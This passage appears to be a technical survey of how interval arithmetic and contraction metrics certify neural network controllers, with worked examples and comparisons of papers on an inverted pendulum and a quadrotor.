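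$$A(x) + A(x)^T + 2cI \preceq 0$$

at every state, the displacement shrinks at least as fast as $e^{-ct}$.

The small network can serve as a controller. Lower its output bias from 5 to 3, so that it returns zero at the centre of the box, and connect it to the plant $\dot x_1 = u$, $\dot x_2 = -x_2$. The network's gradient is $(-2,0)$ or $(-1,1)$, so $A + A^T$ is one of

$$\begin{pmatrix} -4 & 0\\ 0 & -2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \begin{pmatrix} -2 & 1\\ 1 & -2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

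Their largest eigenvalues are $-2$ and $-1$, so the system contracts at rate 0.5. No trajectory leaves the box, because the motion on its boundary never points outward. The distance between any two trajectories therefore at least halves every 1.4 units of time.

Ordinary distance doesn't work for every system. A pendulum's angle changes at a rate equal to its angular velocity, so the top row of $A$ is $(0, 1)$ for every controller. The top left entry of $A + A^T$ is then zero, which rules out a positive $c$. The remedy is to measure displacements by $\delta^T M \delta$, where $M$ is a symmetric matrix with positive eigenvalues. For example,

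$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1\\ -1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}, \quad M = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 1\\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix} \quad\text{give}\quad MA + A^TM = -2I,$$

so the distance measured by $M$ shrinks in every direction, at a rate of at least 0.28.

The matrix $M$, called a contraction metric, can also vary with the state. The full condition is

$$S(x) = M A + A^T M + \dot M + 2cM \preceq 0,$$

where $\dot M$ is the rate at which $M(x)$ changes along a trajectory. If the eigenvalues of $M$ lie between $a$ and $b$, ordinary distances are at most $\sqrt{b/a}\,e^{-ct}$ times their starting values, so they can grow at first. According to *Contraction Theory for Nonlinear Stability Analysis and Learning-based Control* (2021), the existence of a suitable metric is both necessary and sufficient for trajectories to converge exponentially to one another.

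Checking the condition at one state takes a single eigenvalue calculation. But the plant's derivatives, the controller's slopes and the metric all vary with the state, and a region contains infinitely many states. One method is to check a grid of points and require enough margin at each to cover the gaps between them. Preciado (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Synthesis of Contraction Metrics with Certified Verification*, uses this method on systems without a separate controller. For a neural metric with only six hidden neurons and two state variables, the grid has 64 million points. For a simpler metric, Preciado extrapolates from 250,000 points with two state variables to about $4 \times 10^{17}$ with six. Interval bounds avoid the grid because each calculation covers a whole box of states.

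### Bounding every term over a box

In *Verifying Closed-Loop Contractivity of Learning-Based Controllers via Partitioning*, Davydov (2025) trains two neural networks together, a controller and a metric, and bounds every entry of $S(x)$ over a box of states. He assumes a nondecreasing, convex activation function with a continuous second derivative, such as softplus, so the slope intervals follow directly from IBP's pre-activation bounds.

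With these slope intervals, the forward rule bounds the controller's Jacobian. Zakwan and colleagues had used the same rule with one fixed slope range for all neurons, such as $[0.3, 1]$. Their bounds therefore hold for all states but don't tighten when the box shrinks.

The metric is $M(x) = N(x)^T N(x) + \varepsilon I$, where a network computes the matrix $N$ and a small $\varepsilon > 0$ keeps all eigenvalues of $M$ positive. The metric's rate of change $\dot M$ depends on the derivatives of $N$ and on the velocity $f + Bu$. IBP bounds $N$ and $u$, the forward rule bounds the derivatives of $N$, and formulas or interval software give bounds on $f$ and $Df$. Interval multiplication and addition combine these into lower and upper bounds on each entry of $S(x)$.

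### From an interval matrix to one eigenvalue

These bounds still allow infinitely many matrices. Davydov replaces them with a single matrix $\hat S$, which has the upper bounds of $S$ on its diagonal and, everywhere else, the largest absolute value that the bounds allow. For any vector $v$ and any state in the box,

$$v^T S(x)\, v \;\le\; |v|^T\, \hat S\, |v|,$$

where $|v|$ contains the absolute values of the entries of $v$. If $\hat S$ has no positive eigenvalue, the right-hand side is never positive, and the condition holds throughout the box.

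The table shows the results of this check for the system with the small network, using $M = I$ and $c = 0$. A negative eigenvalue $-\eta$ then proves a contraction rate of $\eta/2$.

| Bounds on the controller's gradient | $\hat S$ | Largest eigenvalue | Proven rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward rule: $[-3,-1]$, $[0,3]$ | $\begin{pmatrix} -2 & 3\\ 3 & -2 \end{pmatrix}$ | 1 | none |
| Backward rule: $[-3,-1]$, $[0,2]$ | $\begin{pmatrix} -2 & 2\\ 2 & -2 \end{pmatrix}$ | 0 | 0 |
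| Exact ranges: $[-2,-1]$, $[0,1]$ | $\begin{pmatrix} -2 & 1\\ 1 & -2 \end{pmatrix}$ | $-1$ | 0.5 |

The backward rule proves only that distances never grow, while the forward rule proves nothing.

Zakwan and colleagues use a simpler check, based on Gershgorin's theorem, which requires every row of $\hat S$ to have a negative diagonal entry at least as large in absolute value as the sum of the others. Computing the eigenvalue can succeed where this fails. If the plant's second state decays four times as fast, the forward rule gives

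$$\hat S = \begin{pmatrix} -2 & 3\\ 3 & -8 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The first row fails Gershgorin's test, but the largest eigenvalue is $-0.76$, which proves a rate of 0.38.

As printed, the condition from Zakwan and colleagues also has the wrong sign on the constant that accounts for the plant, so the condition is easier to satisfy when the plant is less stable. Their pendulum experiment uses $M = I$, and no controller can make the pendulum contract in that metric because of the zero in its Jacobian. They nevertheless report a training loss of zero and take it as a proof of contraction. The simulated trajectories did converge to the target.

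The eigenvalue check has its own weakness, because taking absolute values discards signs. A $3 \times 3$ matrix with $-1$ in every entry has no positive eigenvalue, but its $\hat S$ has an eigenvalue of 1. Discarding signs doesn't matter with two states, because the sign of the off-diagonal entry doesn't affect the eigenvalues of a symmetric $2 \times 2$ matrix.

### Partitioning and training

If the check fails on a box, Davydov splits it into $2^n$ smaller boxes, where $n$ is the number of states, and checks each one. The bounds tighten as the boxes shrink, so $\hat S$ approaches the matrix for a single state, but with the off-diagonal entries replaced by their absolute values. With three or more states, splitting cannot recover the original signs.

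Without the smoothness assumption, the partitioning may never finish, even if the system is contracting. For the small ReLU network, splitting never improves the forward rule's bounds at the top left corner, so the largest eigenvalue there would stay at 1. Softplus, which is smooth, avoids this problem.

The same calculation gives the training loss, which is the sum of the positive eigenvalues of $\hat S$ over all boxes. When the loss reaches zero, the contraction condition holds at every state in the region, not just at sampled ones. Training starts on a tiny region around the resting state and enlarges it each time the loss reaches zero.

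The only system tested is an inverted pendulum, which falls over without control. A scaled tanh on the controller's output limits the torque to four times what gravity exerts on a horizontal pendulum. The controller was certified during training for angles within about 160 degrees of upright and angular velocities of at most 5.33 in either direction. Checking each box takes one eigenvalue calculation, and the program processes the boxes in parallel, but the paper reports no running times.

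The derivation sets $c = 0$ for simplicity, so it shows only that distances measured by the metric never grow. A strict margin would give a positive rate. Preciado shows that if the largest eigenvalue of $S(x)$ is always at most $-\eta$ and those of $M$ are always at most $b$, the rate improves by $\eta/(2b)$.

### Rewriting the condition before bounding it

Two formulas that agree at every state can still have different interval bounds, as the factored gradient of the small network showed. Harapanahalli, Coogan and Davydov (2026), in *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis*, apply this to the contraction condition. They write the metric as $M = \Theta^T\Theta + aI$, where a network computes the matrix $\Theta(x)$, and define the asymmetric contraction matrix

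$$G = a(A + cI) + \Theta^T\big[\dot\Theta + \Theta(A + cI)\big].$$

Multiplying out shows that $G + G^T = S$. Therefore $v^T S v = 2\,v^T G v$ for every $v$, and the two matrices give the same condition at any single state.

Their scalar example shows the difference over a box. With one state and $a = 0$, the two expressions are

$$S = \Theta^2 A + A\,\Theta^2 + \Theta\dot\Theta + \dot\Theta\,\Theta + 2c\,\Theta^2, \qquad 2G = 2\,\Theta\big(\dot\Theta + \Theta(A + c)\big).$$

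Let $\Theta \in [0.5, 1]$, $\dot\Theta \in [-2, -1.5]$, $A \in [-1, 1]$ and $c = 0.5$. Interval arithmetic then gives

$$S \in [-5.75,\; 1.5], \qquad 2G \in [-5,\; 0].$$

Only the second interval proves contraction. The first interval's upper end of 1.5 uses $\Theta = 0.5$ where $\Theta$ multiplies $\dot\Theta$ and $\Theta = 1$ in the other terms. In $2G$, the bracketed terms partly cancel before the outer $\Theta$ multiplies them. This gives the exact range when $\Theta$, $\dot\Theta$ and $A$ vary independently, even though $\Theta$ still occurs twice.

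An older form of the condition, which bounds $(\dot\Theta + \Theta A)\,\Theta^{-1}$ when $a = 0$, is also equivalent. But it requires bounds on a matrix inverse, which are hard to compute, whereas $G$ needs only a transpose.

Harapanahalli and colleagues bound the whole expression for $G$ with a linear relaxation instead of bounding the controller's Jacobian first and inserting the result. Terms from the plant, the controller and the metric can therefore cancel where they share states.

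### Corner checks and the quadrotor

They also replace the check on the interval matrix with an exact one. The largest value of $v^T G v$ over all matrices within the bounds takes the upper end of entry $(i,j)$ where $v_i v_j$ is positive and the lower end where it is negative. The choice depends only on the signs of $v$, so $2^n$ matrices are enough. With centre $G_c$ and half-widths $G_r$, they are

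$$G_c + \operatorname{diag}(s)\, G_r \operatorname{diag}(s), \qquad s \in \{-1, 1\}^n .$$

For ten states this gives 1,024 matrices, whereas taking every combination of interval endpoints would give more than $10^{30}$. If none of the 1,024 has a symmetric part with a positive eigenvalue, the whole box is contracting. The check keeps the signs of the entries, so it also accepts the matrix with $-1$ in every entry.

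Training minimizes the largest of these eigenvalues until it is no longer positive. A second term pushes the eigenvalues of $M$ below a chosen bound $b$. The test system is a quadrotor whose ten states are its position, velocity, thrust and three angles. The controller sets the rates at which the thrust and the angles change.

| | Davydov | Harapanahalli and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| System | inverted pendulum | quadrotor |
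| States, control inputs | 2, 1 | 10, 4 |
| Controller | 2 hidden layers of 16 | 2 hidden layers of 32 |
| Metric | 2 hidden layers of 32 | 2 hidden layers of 32 |
| Boxes | 256, refined if training stalls | 100 |
| Training | 20,000 epochs | 10,479 steps |
| Time | not stated | 644 seconds |

The time includes 62 seconds of compilation and was measured on a desktop computer with one consumer graphics card. The 100 boxes come from cutting the ranges of two of the angles, roll and pitch, into ten parts each. This is probably enough because the plant's equations are nonlinear only in these angles and the thrust. Cutting the ranges of all ten states into ten parts each would make $10^{10}$ boxes. The paper tests the rewritten condition, the linear relaxation and the corner checks only in combination, so it doesn't show how much each contributes.

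The certified controller can also follow a planned flight. Let $x'(t)$ be the planned trajectory and $u'(t)$ the input that produces it. The quadrotor then applies

$$u(x) - u(x'(t)) + u'(t),$$

which takes two evaluations of the network. The added terms don't depend on the current state, so they leave the closed-loop Jacobian unchanged when $B$ is constant. They could still affect $\dot M$, so the metric must not vary with the states that the controller pushes directly. Earlier methods had to search for a shortest path in the metric during flight.

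The guarantee is weaker than the simulations suggest. Training used $a = 1$, $b = 50$ and $c = 0.1$, so the bound on ordinary distance starts at $\sqrt{50} \approx 7$ times the initial error and takes about 20 seconds to fall to the initial error.

### Why controllers suit these bounds

A controller's inputs are the physical states, so both networks here have at most ten inputs, while a CIFAR-10 classifier has 3,072. With so few states, it is practical to split them, or to run a check whose computation doubles with each additional state. The forward rule's disadvantage on images also mostly disappears. The pendulum's controller has two inputs and one output, so the forward rule takes only twice as much work as the backward rule. The metric network has two inputs and four outputs, so the forward rule takes less work.

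The networks are also small and have only two hidden layers, which limits how often a slope repeats. Their designers can choose smooth activations and train on the bounds from the start. The proof only has to establish the sign of an eigenvalue, whereas a robustness certificate shrinks in proportion to any overestimate of the Lipschitz constant.

However, a proof that a controller is contracting must cover a whole operating region, not just a small neighbourhood of one image. Preciado trained neural metrics for a two-state model of a power system and verified them afterwards. His main method certified all 20 training runs when both states could vary by up to 0.25, but none when the range was 0.5. Raising the limit on the number of boxes from 8,191 to 65,535 allowed it to certify two of the 20. For the smaller region he also found a constant matrix that works, so a successful neural metric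 does not show that the problem needed one.

### What the proof leaves out

The contraction condition applies only inside the certified region, and neither controller paper proves that trajectories stay there. If the metric is constant and the region is a box, the two trajectories being compared only need to stay inside it. Preciado points out that if the metric varies, the path connecting them must also stay inside.

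For the quadrotor, Harapanahalli and colleagues require a tube around the planned flight to fit inside the region. Their simplest test uses a ball around each planned state and allows a starting error of $1/\sqrt{50}$ times the ball's radius. Roll and pitch can vary by only $\pi/8$ (0.39 radians), so this test covers combined starting errors of at most 0.056. The simulations started anywhere in the region, and the proof doesn't cover the trajectories that left it and came back. Harapanahalli and colleagues leave proofs that trajectories stay in the region, and limits on the control inputs, to future work.

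Both papers also assume that the equations of the plant are exact. Davydov lists robustness to unmodelled dynamics among the general benefits of contraction, but neither paper calculates how much error its certificates tolerate. Preciado gives a formula for this. Suppose the true system moves at the modelled speed plus an error $d(x)$ of size at most $\delta_0$, whose Jacobian has norm at most $\delta_1$. With $\eta$ and $b$ as before, the metric still proves contraction if

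$$\eta > \mu_1\,\delta_0 + 2b\,\delta_1,$$

where $\mu_1$ bounds how fast the metric changes with the state. He derives this for systems without a control input, but it also applies to a plant together with a fixed controller.

For the system with the small network, the exact gradient ranges give $\eta = 1$, $b = 1$ and $\mu_1 = 0$, so the proof tolerates any error whose Jacobian has norm below 0.5. The backward rule's bounds give $\eta = 0$, so the proof tolerates no such error. A constant push that the model omits doesn't affect the condition, but it moves the resting state and can drive trajectories out of the box.

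The tolerance can be very small. On one of Preciado's benchmarks, where speeds reach about 6, the certificate allows an error of about 0.003. In his samples, the condition still held at four times that error. In practice, bounding the error's Jacobian is the harder part, because a model can match measured speeds closely and still have the wrong derivatives.

In *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks*, Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2026) include the error in the condition from the start. They train a Lyapunov function, a kind of energy, and require it to decrease along every trajectory under every disturbance up to a known size. The proof shows that trajectories stay inside a region and end up near the resting state, though not necessarily at it. They test the method on six simulated systems, including a cart with a pole and a planar quadrotor.

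Rounding error is another gap. Preciado rounds every bound outward so that any verified property also holds in exact arithmetic. Neither controller paper describes doing this. Without outward rounding, an eigenvalue computed as just below zero could actually be slightly positive.
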